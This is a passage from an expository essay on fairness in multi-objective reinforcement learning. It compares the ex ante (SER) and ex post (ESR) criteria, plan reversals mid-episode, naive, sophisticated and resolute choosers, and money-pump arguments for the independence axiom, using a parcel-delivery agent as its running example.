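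Karni's account supports SER only in part. Suppose a developer secretly tosses a coin before deployment, and the agent then always delivers to the household that won. People who know only how the agent behaves would see blatant favouritism. Karni would rank this agent below one that tosses a coin publicly, even though each household's chances were the same at the start. SER gives both agents a value of 2 if the expectation is taken from before the developer's toss.

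### The household that gets nothing

Someone who cares about equality of results would see no improvement in the toss, because afterwards one household has four parcels and the other has none, as if the agent had chosen A or B outright. ESR with a symmetric utility function represents this view.

A supporter of Diamond can reply that the inequality is unavoidable when the good is indivisible. But SER also ranks the coin above C, which gives each household one parcel, and ranks the coin equal to a guaranteed two parcels each. Diamond's example supports neither ranking, since it compares the coin only with giving the good outright to one person.

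A designer who wants to respect both kinds of fairness could take a weighted average of the two criteria:

| Option | SER | ESR | 0.4 × SER + 0.6 × ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: (1,1) for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L: A or B on a fair coin | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A or B outright | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined ranking is attractive because it puts equal shares first, the coin toss second and outright favouritism last. But it violates independence, which ESR satisfies, because it ranks A and B as equally good and a coin toss between them as better. It also violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which SER satisfies, because it prefers C to the coin toss although both households expect more from the coin toss. Both violations remain whatever the weights, as long as both weights are positive, because the coin toss is still better than A but worse than some guaranteed equal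 share of slightly under two parcels.

Another approach sets a separate test for each kind of fairness. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, mention research on fair division that does this. In one such pair of tests, the first requires that nobody prefers another person's prospects to their own before the draw. The second requires that, after the draw, nobody would still envy another person if one item were removed from that person's share. Diamond's coin passes both, since removing the single good leaves the winner with nothing. So does the coin for the sealed crate. If the agent could deliver the parcels separately, L would fail the second test, because a household with no parcels would still envy one with three. These tests therefore allow a lottery for goods that cannot be divided, but not as a substitute for sharing.

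### Compromise between parts of one agent

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, extends the argument from societies to any agent that must reconcile several sets of preferences. He proposes ranking lotteries by the geometric mean of the expected utilities of the agent's parts. With two equally weighted parts, this gives the same ranking as SER with the product as the utility function.

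His example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he does not. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following utilities fit the story, with California worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob:

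| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Adding the same chance of California to both cities reverses the couple's ranking, which independence forbids. Garrabrant thinks the couple are being fair, not irrational, because Bob does so well if they end up in California, the likely outcome, that Alice should get her choice of city if they don't.

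One reply is that the couple's utilities should depend on whether the job came through, so that Atlanta after a failed application counts as a different outcome from Atlanta with no application. This is Broome's strategy again, and it raises the same question of which differences can legitimately distinguish outcomes.

Another reply is that Bob should compensate Alice enough for living in Boston that both could be better off than under the agreement. Garrabrant accepts that the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate. He chose the example of where to spend their lives because compensation might be impossible for a decision that large. The argument is therefore limited to goods whose loss nothing else can make up for, much as Diamond's example depends on an indivisible good.

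The most basic objection is that a couple has no preferences of its own. Alice and Bob each have preferences, but they share only a procedure for settling disputes, which need not satisfy axioms about rational preference. Garrabrant responds by asking why Bob, who also has conflicting wishes, should count as having preferences if the couple does not. The objection changes little in practice for a machine, because the agent still has to maximise something whether the designer calls the rule a preference or a procedure.

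In a related example, two AI systems consider merging into one. One system's goal is to turn at least 60 per cent of all available resources into paperclips, and the other's is to turn at least 60 per cent into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the merged system maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would put everything into whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 51 per cent and 49 per cent. The other system would get nothing, so it would refuse to merge. They could instead choose the merged system's goal by tossing a coin that both trust. The merged system would then be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, and the fairness would come entirely from the agreement that created it.

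### Objectives that are not people

Suppose a delivery robot's two objectives are speed and saving energy. It scores (4,0) if it races, (0,4) if it crawls and (1,1) at a moderate pace. If utility is the smaller component, SER recommends tossing a coin between racing and crawling, as it did for the households. But here no person has a claim to a fair chance, so racing every time wrongs nobody. The only argument left for averaging is that the owner cares about the totals over many trips, and in that case the robot can alternate between racing and crawling without a coin.

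The defence from fair chances applies best when each component measures how well a particular person does, these people have equal claims, and the good is hard to divide. Many objectives meet these conditions only partly. For example, saving energy may represent the interests of residents who share a weak power supply. Whether the defence applies then depends partly on whether a draw gives those residents a real chance of something they want, and on how closely the reward tracks their welfare.

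For some objectives that are not people, a product of averages gives the right answer for a different reason. Suppose a robot needs two parts to finish a repair, and x and y are 1 if it finds the first and second part and 0 otherwise. The utility of an episode is xy, and its average is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y).

The covariance measures whether the two successes tend to occur together. If the successes are independent, the covariance is zero and SER agrees with ESR. For the delivery coin, the product of the averages is 4 but the average product is 0, because whenever one household gains, the other gets nothing. A designer who uses the product of averages for such a task is therefore relying on the successes being uncorrelated, not on fairness.

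### Expected and realised fairness in learning systems

Research on fairness in machine learning uses both criteria. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe an autonomous truck that serves two large clients. Its utility is the smaller of the two clients' expected numbers of deliveries, so it follows the SER criterion. One existing method picks a policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. If each policy serves only one client, the result is fair on average, but in each episode one of the clients gets nothing and might end its contract. The remedy is to remember past deliveries, as in the two-round delivery task.

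More recent methods differ in what they treat as fair. RAVI, an algorithm by Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), uses realised returns, so a simulated taxi gets no credit for giving a neglected queue of passengers a good chance of a ride. The method by Kim and colleagues (2026) can use either realised or expected returns. Mertens and colleagues (2026) used both in their toxic-exposure experiment, where a fair lottery for the worst task would not undo the damage to whoever was given the task.

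Barak and Talgam-Cohen study the same choice outside reinforcement learning. People report where they live, and a mechanism chooses where to build a facility that each person wants to be close to. Earlier work judged random mechanisms by the expected distance to the facility for whoever ends up furthest away. Barak and Talgam-Cohen propose using the largest expected distance of any person instead, which corresponds to SER with the smaller component as the utility.

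Suppose two people live at −1 and 1 on a line, and a coin flip decides which of them gets the facility at home. One then travels 2 and the other 0, so each has an expected distance of 1. If the facility were at the midpoint, each would travel exactly 1. The coin flip and the midpoint are equally good by the ex ante measure, but the coin flip is twice as bad by the ex post measure.

A practical advantage of the coin is that nobody gains by lying. If the mechanism used the midpoint, the person at 1 could claim to live at 3 and get the facility at 1. Under the coin, the same lie would put the facility at −1 or 3, both a distance of 2 from them, whereas honesty gives an expected distance of 1. On a line, choosing between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations with equal probability is the best possible mechanism by the ex ante measure. By the ex post measure, no mechanism that makes honesty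 the best policy can guarantee less than 1.5 times the minimum.

The advantage shrinks in higher dimensions. In a plane, Barak and Talgam-Cohen's best mechanism guarantees at most 1.598 times the lowest possible cost ex ante, while no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee less than 1.605 times ex post. As the number of dimensions grows, the best achievable ratio approaches 2 by both measures, and always building at one fixed person's home already achieves 2. Even on a line, the better ex ante ratio does not shorten the loser's journey, which in the two-person example is twice as long as the journey to the midpoint.

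## How the best plan can reverse in mid-episode

In most of the examples so far, the agent has to choose before the coin lands. Suppose that in the delivery task it can choose afterwards. If the coin lands tails, the second household gets four parcels, giving the return B = (0,4), and the episode ends. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between A = (4,0) and C = (1,1).

The agent can compare these options before the toss, as parts of a plan, and again after heads:

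| Plan | Average return before the toss | SER value before the toss | SER value after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A after heads | (2,2) | 2 | 0 |
| Choose C after heads | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to choose A. If the coin lands heads, the agent then prefers C, even though the plan already accounted for heads.

This is the earlier violation of independence, now occurring between two points in an episode. Before the toss, the choice is between ½A + ½B and ½C + ½B. After heads, it is between A and C. Independence requires the two options to rank in the same order in both columns. Under ESR they do, because choosing C is worth 0.5 before the toss and 1 after heads, while choosing A is worth 0 both times.

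The conflict remains even if the agent can randomise its choice after heads. If it chooses A with probability q after heads, its average return before the toss is ((1 + 3q)/2, (5 − q)/2). The smaller component is highest at q = 1, when the agent always chooses A. Once the coin lands heads, its average return is (1 + 3q, 1 − q), and the smaller component is highest at q = 0, when it always chooses C. The conflict also remains if the coin is biased towards heads. If heads has a probability h above ½, the best plan from the start is to choose A with probability (1 − h)/h, which is above zero unless heads is certain. An agent that can't randomise avoids the conflict if h is above 0.8, because it then plans to choose C from the start.

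### Three ways to re-evaluate a plan

Whether the agent changes its mind depends on what it counts when it looks again. Leave discounting aside, and let **a** be the accrued reward and **f** the expected future reward from some way of continuing. Let p be the probability, at the start, that an episode reaches this point, and let **m** be the plan's average return in the episodes that do not. The agent could then maximise any of these:

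- u(**f**), which counts only future reward
- u(**a** + **f**), which also counts accrued reward
- u(p(**a** + **f**) + (1 − p)**m**), which counts the whole plan, including the branches that did not occur

A second task shows the difference between the first two. The agent gives the first household four parcels for certain, and then chooses between (0,4) and (1,1). The best plan from the start is (0,4), because it brings the total to (4,4), worth 4, whereas (1,1) brings it to (5,1), worth 1.

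| What the agent counts | After heads: A against C | After a certain (4,0): (0,4) against (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward | 0 against 1 | 0 against 1 |
| Accrued and future reward | 0 against 1 | 4 against 1 |
| The whole plan | 2 against 0.5 | 4 against 1 |

In the second task, the agent changes its plan only if it ignores the first delivery. After the coin toss, however, counting the accrued reward does not help, because no parcels have arrived yet. To keep to its original plan, the agent would also have to count the four parcels that the second household would have received on tails.

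The best plan always stays best if the agent keeps evaluating the whole plan. If another continuation had a higher value by the third formula, the agent could have improved the original plan by including it, so that plan would not have been the best one.

When p is 1, the third formula reduces to the second. An SER agent that remembers its accrued reward can therefore reverse its plan only if the episode could have gone differently by chance. Under ESR, remembering the accrued reward is always enough to prevent a reversal, because the value of the whole plan is p times the expected utility given that the episode has reached this point, plus a term for the other branches that doesn't depend on how the agent continues.

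### When the best policy stays the best

Rodriguez-Soto studies when a policy that is best from the starting state is also best from every later state, counting only future reward. In one example, the agent first collects (1,0) whatever it does, and then chooses between (2,20) and (3,1). The utility function, √(x² + 1) + y/20, is smooth and rises with both objectives.

Measured from the start, choosing (2,20) gives a total of (3,20), with an SER value of about 4.16, and choosing (3,1) gives a total of (4,1), with a value of about 4.17, so (3,1) is better. After the first step, the remaining rewards are worth about 3.24 for (2,20) and 3.21 for (3,1), so (2,20) is better. Mixing the two choices does not help at either point, so no policy is best from both states.

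The best plan can also reverse under ESR. With u(x, y) = x² + y², suppose that the agent collects (1,0) and then chooses between (0,6) and (4,4). The better choice is (4,4) if utility is applied to the total reward (41 against 37), but (0,6) if it is applied only to the remaining reward (36 against 32). The reversal can also happen with a single objective. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent collects 10 and then chooses between a sure 19 and an equal chance of 10 or 30. The utility function rises much more steeply between 10 and 20 than elsewhere. From the start, the gamble has the higher expected utility (300 against 290), but after the first step, when only the remaining reward is counted, the sure reward does (181 against 155).

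An agent that adds its accrued reward to its future reward would not change its plan in any of these three examples. They show that a policy needs to take the past into account, which is a less serious problem than the conflict in the coin example.

Rodriguez-Soto also proves that the conflict never arises under SER if u has the form g(**w**·**x**), the condition under which SER satisfies independence. Any policy that is best from the start is then also best from every state it can reach.

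The theorem's condition is sufficient, and for continuous utility functions it is also necessary if the result has to hold for every task. Any continuous u that fails the condition violates independence, so there are lotteries X and Y such that X is better than Y, but some mixture containing Y is at least as good as the same mixture with X in place of Y. (A standard version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes only that mixing never undoes a strict preference, so independence would hold if there were no such lotteries.) If chance does the mixing first and the agent chooses between X and Y afterwards, choosing Y is an optimal plan at the start but the worse choice when the agent has to make it.

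Rodriguez-Soto calls policies that are best at the start but not later "contradictory policies", and warns that current algorithms, which optimise only from the start, can't detect them. If u is continuous, each state considered separately has a best policy, so the algorithm finds an optimum and gives no sign that the optima for different states conflict. Rodriguez-Soto proposes developing algorithms that find policies that are best from every state, or at least test whether a policy is. That test is too strict, because it would reject giving four parcels to the second household after the first has certainly received four, which is plainly right. A test that counted accrued reward would pass that policy and still detect the conflict in the coin example.

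Constraints on averages can cause the same reversal. Under the earlier constraint that the second household must receive at least one parcel on average, the agent plans to choose A. Once the coin lands heads, choosing A would break the constraint, so the agent switches to C.

Moshe Haviv showed in 1996 that the only optimal policy in a constrained Markov decision process can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state the agent reaches. He found that the problem disappears if the constraint must hold in every possible episode instead of on average. For example, if the second household must get at least one parcel in every delivery episode, the constraint rules out A from the start, so the agent plans to choose C and does so.

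### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

An agent whose preferences will reverse can deal with this in different ways. To compare them, suppose that before the toss the agent can also skip the coin and deliver C for certain, which has an SER value of 1.

A naive chooser always follows the plan that looks best at the moment. It accepts the coin because the plan to choose A after heads is worth 2. If the coin lands heads, it chooses C instead. Its actual behaviour averages (0.5, 2.5), with a value of 0.5, so it would have done better by its original standard to skip the coin.

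A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. It knows that it would choose C after heads, so it values the coin at 0.5 and delivers C at once. It never departs from its plan, but it gets a value of 1 when 2 was available.

A resolute chooser accepts the coin, follows its original plan and chooses A after heads, even though C would look better if it considered only what could still happen. It gets the full value of 2.

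Bradley and Stefánsson write in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication. But here a sophisticated agent is better off, by its own measure, if it doesn't see the coin before deciding. If it had to decide what to do on heads before seeing the coin, it would choose A, and its policy would be worth 2. If it sees the coin first and has to take part, its policy is worth only 0.5.

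Bradley and Stefánsson do not think it is irrational to avoid information in such cases. Someone who tosses a coin to treat two people fairly has good reason to decide who gets the good if it lands heads before looking at the coin, because once they know the result, the toss can no longer give both people a chance. This defence applies to an agent that values fair chances, but not to every SER agent.

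The three kinds of chooser behave differently only if their preferences reverse. If they do, a trader may be able to profit from a naive chooser, and a sophisticated one has a reason to bind itself in advance or even to change its preferences.

### Which learning methods change course

A learning algorithm's design can make the agent behave like any of the three kinds of chooser. One kind of algorithm adjusts the whole policy to raise u of the average return from the starting state. In the coin example, choosing A after heads raises this value from 0.5 to 2, so the agent learns to choose A. After training, it looks up its action for each state without calculating any utilities, so it still chooses A when the coin lands heads, as a resolute chooser would. But if a developer trained it further on episodes that begin after heads, it would learn to choose C.

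An agent that replans at every step and applies u only to expected future reward is naive. Before the toss, it plans to choose A, but after heads it replans and chooses C.

For each state and action, multi-objective Q-learning learns a vector that estimates the average future return, and it then takes the action whose vector has the highest utility. After heads, the vectors are (4,0) for A and (1,1) for C, so it chooses C. Given this choice, the value it passes back to the coin toss is (0.5, 2.5). If the agent can skip the coin toss, it does so and delivers C at once, as a sophisticated chooser would. Its policy has an SER value of 1, although a policy with an SER value of 2 exists.

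Ding and colleagues trace this failure to local decision-making. The right action after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails and on how likely tails was, but Q-learning relies only on information about the present state.

Their baseline algorithm partly fixes this by keeping a running total of expected rather than actual rewards. Suppose chance gives four parcels to one of the two households, and the agent then chooses between (0,3) and (1,1). The expected accrued reward is (2,2), so the agent compares (2,5) with (3,3) and always chooses (1,1). This gives an SER value of 3, the best possible. An agent that counted the actual accrued reward would choose (0,3) after (4,0) and (1,1) after (0,4). The totals would then be (4,3) and (1,5), which average (2.5, 4), for an SER value of only 2.5.

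This works because chance affects only the rewards, so the agent faces the same choice either way. If only heads leads to a choice, the expected accrued reward after heads is still zero, and the agent chooses C. Ding and colleagues explain that such a total describes only the path the agent has taken, whereas SER depends on all the paths it could have taken.

They describe another algorithm, K-learning, whose values depend on the whole course of the episode. It usually finds the best SER policy in small test tasks, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. In their own experiments, they therefore look for methods that could handle larger tasks. One method has the agent choose an "option", which fixes its actions for several steps ahead. In the coin example, an option could be "choose A if the coin lands heads", and an agent that had to carry it out would be resolute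 by design.

The experiments trained each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted how often it ended with the best SER policy. The paper reports that the methods have limitations and that errors in the estimated values are a critical problem. They are especially harmful when utility depends on a threshold. In one example, two actions have values of (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). Utility is the second component if the first is above 8.8, and that component minus 100 otherwise. (The paper gives the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only with 8.8.) The first action has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the first component of the second action by just 0.5, it assigns that action a utility of 6 and prefers it. When a trained agent departs from the best plan, the cause may therefore be just a poor estimate.

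### Hammond's argument for independence

For some economists, reversals like the one in the coin example are a reason to accept the independence axiom. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, derives the axiom from three assumptions about a rule for making choices in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events:

- The rule applies to every finite tree.
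- It recommends the same choice at a given point whether that point lies within a larger tree or begins a tree of its own. Hammond calls this consistency.
- If two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule selects the same lotteries in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

Independence follows from consistency and consequentialism. Suppose a tree gives Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise offers a choice between X and Y, where X, Y and Z are any lotteries. By consistency, the agent chooses as it would if it were simply offered X or Y, so it ends up with pX + (1−p)Z exactly when it prefers X to Y. By consequentialism, it must make the same choice when a different tree offers pX + (1−p)Z and pY + (1−p)Z directly, so it prefers the first mixture exactly when it prefers X to Y.

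In the coin example, an agent that chooses C over A when that is the only choice must also choose C after heads, and must therefore choose ½C + ½B over ½A + ½B when offered the two mixtures directly. An SER agent chooses ½A + ½B, so it must violate one of the assumptions. A resolute agent violates consistency, because it chooses A after heads but would choose C if the same choice were a separate problem. Naive and sophisticated agents violate consequentialism, because they end up with ½C + ½B when the choice comes after the coin, but take ½A + ½B when they choose between the mixtures directly.

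(Other writers use the terms differently. Bradley and Stefánsson use "consequentialism" for the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which is close to Hammond's consistency.)

Hammond also derives a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries from the three assumptions, and reports that any such ranking that satisfies independence meets them. ESR therefore meets these assumptions when the consequences are the returns of whole episodes. A lexicographic ranking also meets them, but it violates a fourth assumption that Hammond adds, that behaviour is continuous as probabilities change. Under all four assumptions, the agent must maximise expected utility.

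The argument depends mostly on the consistency assumption. Hammond calls this assumption "almost tautological" because an agent at a decision point faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation that differs from the present one has no force. That is true of an agent that decides afresh at each point. But a trained policy may contain only the earlier recommendation, because it was optimised before the episode began. For such an agent, consistency is a substantive claim about how its designer should have trained it, and that claim needs an argument.

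The first assumption is also questionable for a machine with a single task. If the agent never has to choose after a chance event, its preferences can violate independence without its plans ever reversing. Hammond replies that a complete theory must handle any problem that might arise, including hypothetical ones. This argument is more persuasive for an agent used in many environments than for one that makes the same choice every day.

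As an exception, Hammond allows that an earlier recommendation may still have force if the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters ethically. The consequences should then include the resolution and whether the agent kept it. Choosing A after planning to do so would be a different outcome from choosing A without a plan, so the SER agent's choices would no longer have to break any of the assumptions. Hammond accepts that widening the consequences without limit makes consequentialism a tautology, and would prefer people to argue about which consequences matter. Broome's proposal to treat winning after a fair draw as a separate outcome raised the same question.

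### Machina's mother and the risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents that violate independence but keep to their plans. His example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. If the coin favours her daughter, her son could ask for another toss, because his mother prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat outright. She can reply that he has had his chance.

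Machina argues that a risk remains relevant after someone has borne it. The mother preferred the toss because it gave both children a chance. Both have now had that chance, so a second toss would not have the same value as the first.

An SER agent that counts only future reward has no reason to reject the son's argument. With the sealed crate, it prefers a coin toss to delivering to either household, so a naive agent wants to toss again whatever the result. If tossing carries no penalty and there is no deadline, it never delivers the crate.

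Evaluating the whole plan solves this. If the agent would toss again after heads but not after tails, the first household has a ¼ chance of getting the crate and the second has ¾. The average return is (1,3), which is worth 1 instead of 2. Bradley and Stefánsson use the same probabilities to explain that the mother shouldn't toss again because a second toss would favour the child who lost the first.

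They also consider a harder case, in which a third option is better than either result of the toss. A decision-maker can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin between two others, at a small loss ε to the winner. Many people who care about fairness would toss the coin. But once it has landed, giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss and, if only the future counts, would look just as fair as giving it to the winner.

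An SER agent whose u is the sum of the square roots of the three people's returns has this preference. Tossing the coin has utility √(2(1 − ε)) and giving the good to the first person has utility 1, so the agent prefers the coin as long as ε is below ½. After the toss, honouring the result has utility √(1 − ε), which is less than 1. A naive agent therefore breaks its promise and gives the good to the first person, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and never tosses the coin.

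Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, since people do use coins to treat each other fairly. In their view, the toss benefits both participants by giving each a chance, and ignoring the result would destroy that benefit. An agent that cares about chances therefore has a reason to honour the result even after the coin has landed. Because the agent can foresee this reason, it can be both sophisticated and resolute, which the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice.

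The same reasoning can apply to the delivery example. The first household faced an even chance of getting nothing in return for an even chance of four parcels. If the agent switches to C after heads, the first household still gets nothing on tails but now gets only one parcel on heads. Its expected number of parcels falls from 2 to 0.5, while the second household's rises from 2 to 2.5.

### The cost of counting what did not happen

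Under Machina's approach, two agents in the same situation with the same options may have to act differently because of events that never happened. Suppose a second agent also chooses between A and C after heads, but on tails the first household would have received the four parcels. Choosing A would give an average of (4, 0), worth 0, and choosing C would give (2.5, 0.5), worth 0.5, so this agent should choose C, although the first agent should choose A.

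After heads, the agent may also not know what would have happened on tails. Suppose tails would have given it a choice between B and C. If it assumes that it would have chosen B, it should choose A after heads, because A on heads and B on tails is worth 2, while C on heads and B on tails is worth 0.5. If it assumes that it would have chosen C, it should choose C after heads, because C on both sides is worth 1, while ½A + ½C averages (2.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.5. The agent has no reason to abandon either A on heads and B on tails or C on both sides after the toss, although the first plan is worth twice as much as the second.

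The usual method in the literature assumes a fixed choice at such points. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* calls this "committed updating" and proposes an alternative, "strategic updating", that also preserves dynamic consistency. An agent that still has the policy it was trained on can easily find the fixed choice, because the policy specifies what it would have done on tails. An agent that has kept only its present state and accrued reward can't recover that choice.

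Like the defence from fair chances, Machina's defence is strongest when the objectives are people's interests. It is weaker for a robot whose objectives are speed and saving energy, because no one has a claim to the result of the toss.

If the same two households share many independent episodes, the agent has a different reason to keep the plan. The tails branch happens on other days, so the agent can count it without giving weight to events that never occur. In a single episode, the agent lacks this reason, and the case for resoluteness has to depend on the value of chances.

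### People who even out the chances twice

People also reverse their choices in this way. Suppose a raffle has ten red tickets and ten blue ones. One household holds all the red tickets, and you decide how to divide the blue tickets between that household and a second one. If you want both to have an equal chance, you give all ten to the second household. If you then learn that the winning ticket is blue and may divide the blue tickets again, the same goal leads you to give each household five.

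In a laboratory experiment, most people strictly preferred to give each household an even chance from this point on. But if you always do this, the first household's chance at the start is 75 per cent and the second's is only 25 per cent. The first household wins whenever the ticket is red, which happens half the time, and also wins half the time when the ticket is blue.

A naive SER agent that maximises the smaller of the two households' chances makes the same choices. At the start, it gives all the blue tickets to the second household, so that each household's chance is one half. After learning that the ticket is blue, it compares only the remaining chances and gives each household five of the blue tickets. If it evaluated the whole plan instead, it would leave all the blue tickets with the second household, as Machina's mother would.

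People who reverse their plan may still have consistent preferences, because they may be following a simple rule of evening out the chances whenever they have a choice, without any aim for the overall chances. To help separate the two explanations, one could ask them in advance what they would want done with the blue tickets and whether they would like to make their first division final. Someone who wanted equal overall chances would want to make it final, whereas someone who followed the rule would plan to divide the tickets again.

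The difference matters to a designer who wants to learn a utility function from such choices. The first division of the tickets fits SER with the smaller chance as the utility, but an agent trained to maximise that utility from the start would refuse the second division, which most people want.

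## Whether such an agent can be exploited

A naive agent buys the coin because it plans to keep the result, but once the coin has landed it would rather have C. A trader who knows this can sell it the coin and then sell C back to it. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves it worse off for certain.

Suppose the agent holds C = (1,1), a claim to one parcel for each household, and no parcels go out until trading is over. For each trade, the agent gives the trader 0.1 parcels per household from food the households already have, so returns can be slightly negative.

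| Offer | If the agent refuses | If the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: the coin in exchange for C | (1,1), worth 1 | (1.9, 1.9) on average, worth 1.9 |
| After heads: C in exchange for A | (3.9, −0.1), worth −0.1 | (0.8, 0.8), worth 0.8 |
| After tails: C in exchange for B | (−0.1, 3.9), worth −0.1 | (0.8, 0.8), worth 0.8 |

Accepting has the higher SER value at each point, so the agent ends with (0.8, 0.8) however the coin lands, although it could have kept (1, 1) by refusing to trade. It again holds a claim to one parcel for each household, so the trader can repeat the trades with another coin. Earlier fees lower every option by the same amount and never change the agent's choice, so each household loses another 0.2 parcels in every round.

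The fees can also be much higher. The agent will pay almost 1 per household for the coin, because the coin is worth 2 and C is worth 1. It will pay almost 1 again to get C back, because A and B are each worth 0. One round can therefore take nearly two parcels from each household, which is nearly twice what the agent's claim was worth at the start.

An ESR agent refuses the first trade, since the coin is worth −0.1 to it after the fee. An SER agent is protected if it evaluates the whole plan, because keeping the result gives an average of (1.9, 1.9), while swapping after heads but not after tails gives (0.35, 2.35) and swapping after both gives (0.8, 0.8). Remembering the accrued reward does not protect it, because only the fee has accrued when it decides whether to swap.

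Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns both sides to exactly where they started, with no lottery settled, so the trader can repeat it at once. A weak pump leaves the agent with what it would have had without trading, minus the fees, but lotteries may have been settled along the way. Armstrong argues that transitivity protects an agent from strong pumps and independence protects it from weak ones. He adds that the opportunity for a weak pump may never recur. The delivery pump is weak by his definition because the coin has landed. The trader can still repeat it with any new coin, because the agent begins and ends each round with a sure claim.

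The pump works only if the trader makes the offers one at a time. If the trader proposed both trades as a package, the agent would compare (1,1) with a sure (0.8, 0.8) and refuse. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that losses from trades are evidence of irrational preferences only if the offers were made together, not in sequence. Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006).

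### Which utility functions a trader can exploit

Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, works out which preferences make such schemes possible. He considers lotteries over money and an outsider who knows the agent's preferences. The outsider can arrange for a risk to resolve in stages and offer a swap at each stage.

If the agent satisfies independence, the outsider can never lead it to a lottery that is worse by first-order stochastic dominance, meaning one that is no more likely to exceed any given amount and less likely to exceed some amounts. The outsider can profit without any chance of a loss if the agent violates independence and starts from a certain kind of risky position, at least one of which always exists. The second result assumes the outsider can observe how the agent's initial risk turns out.

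Whether an outsider can exploit an agent that starts with a sure amount depends on whether the agent's preferences are quasi-convex, meaning that it never prefers a mixture of lotteries to the better of its parts. Green proves that no outsider can lead an agent with quasi-convex preferences from a sure amount to a lottery that the sure amount dominates. If the preferences are not quasi-convex, an outsider can do this from at least one sure amount.

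The same reasoning applies to return vectors. A utility equal to the smaller component is not quasi-convex, because the coin is worth 2 although A and B are each worth 0. In Green's construction, the agent starts with a sure return of (2,2), which it values exactly as much as the coin. It swaps this for the coin, then swaps the result, A or B, for a sure return of (0,0), which it values equally. The agent has lost its entire return through trades it considered fair, and with a small bonus for each trade, it would have preferred trading to not trading.

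If the utility function never favours mixing, the trader needs the agent to start with a gamble. The earlier example, parcels per hour, is such a function, and mixing each option equally with a breakdown that wastes five hours reverses their order. Suppose the agent starts with an equal chance of delivering three parcels in one hour or having a breakdown, which gives a rate of 0.5. For 0.1 parcels, the trader replaces the three parcels in one hour with ten in five, which raises the rate to 0.98. If no breakdown occurs, the agent gives up another 0.1 parcels to swap back, because that raises its rate from 1.98 to 2.8. Compared with not trading, the agent loses 0.2 parcels if there is no breakdown and 0.1 if there is one.

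Green concludes that his results strongly support quasi-convexity but support independence only with qualifications, since someone might never start from the risky positions that make exploitation possible. This qualification is weaker for a reinforcement learning agent, because most environments involve chance from the start.

He also suggests that if people learned their preferences, they would learn to avoid those that lose money in this way. This argument does not carry over directly to an SER agent, because the designer chooses u and training changes only the policy.

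### A pump for agents with foresight

A sophisticated agent avoids the first pump. It foresees that if it buys the coin, it will swap the result for C and end with (0.8, 0.8), so it keeps (1, 1). It thereby gives up an average of (2, 2), which it could have if it could trust itself to keep the result.

The agent would therefore give up almost 1 per household for a device that prevented the second trade. It would give up the same amount to avoid learning the result until trading was over, because before it learns the result, its claim still averages (2,2) and it would not choose to swap.

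Foresight also blocks the simplest money pump against someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The lecture notes *Risk* explain that such a person can look ahead and stop before the last trade, but that a redesigned series of offers still makes them pay for something they could have kept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a similar pump against agents who violate independence.

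In the delivery task, the agent already holds the coin, and the trader offers to go away for 0.1 parcels per household. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the trader will offer C in exchange for A and ask for nothing else. If it lands tails, the agent keeps B.

| Plan | Average return | SER value |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the trader to leave | (1.9, 1.9) | 1.9 |
| Refuse, then accept C after heads | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 |
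| Refuse both offers | (2,2) | 2 |

Refusing both offers is best, but a sophisticated agent knows that it would accept C after heads. It therefore expects 1.9 if it pays and 0.5 if it doesn't, so it pays. Whichever way the coin lands, it has 0.1 less for each household than if it had refused both offers. It would pay up to 1.5 to avoid an offer that it is free to decline. The trader has good reason to make that offer, since exchanging C for A gains the trader four parcels for two.

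This pump does not work on a naive agent, which refuses to pay because it plans to refuse the second offer too. After heads it accepts C, which is a poor result by its original standard but is not worse for both households. A trader therefore needs a different scheme for each kind of agent.

Gustafsson uses this pump to argue that independence is a requirement of rationality. His argument rests on these premises:

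- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account.
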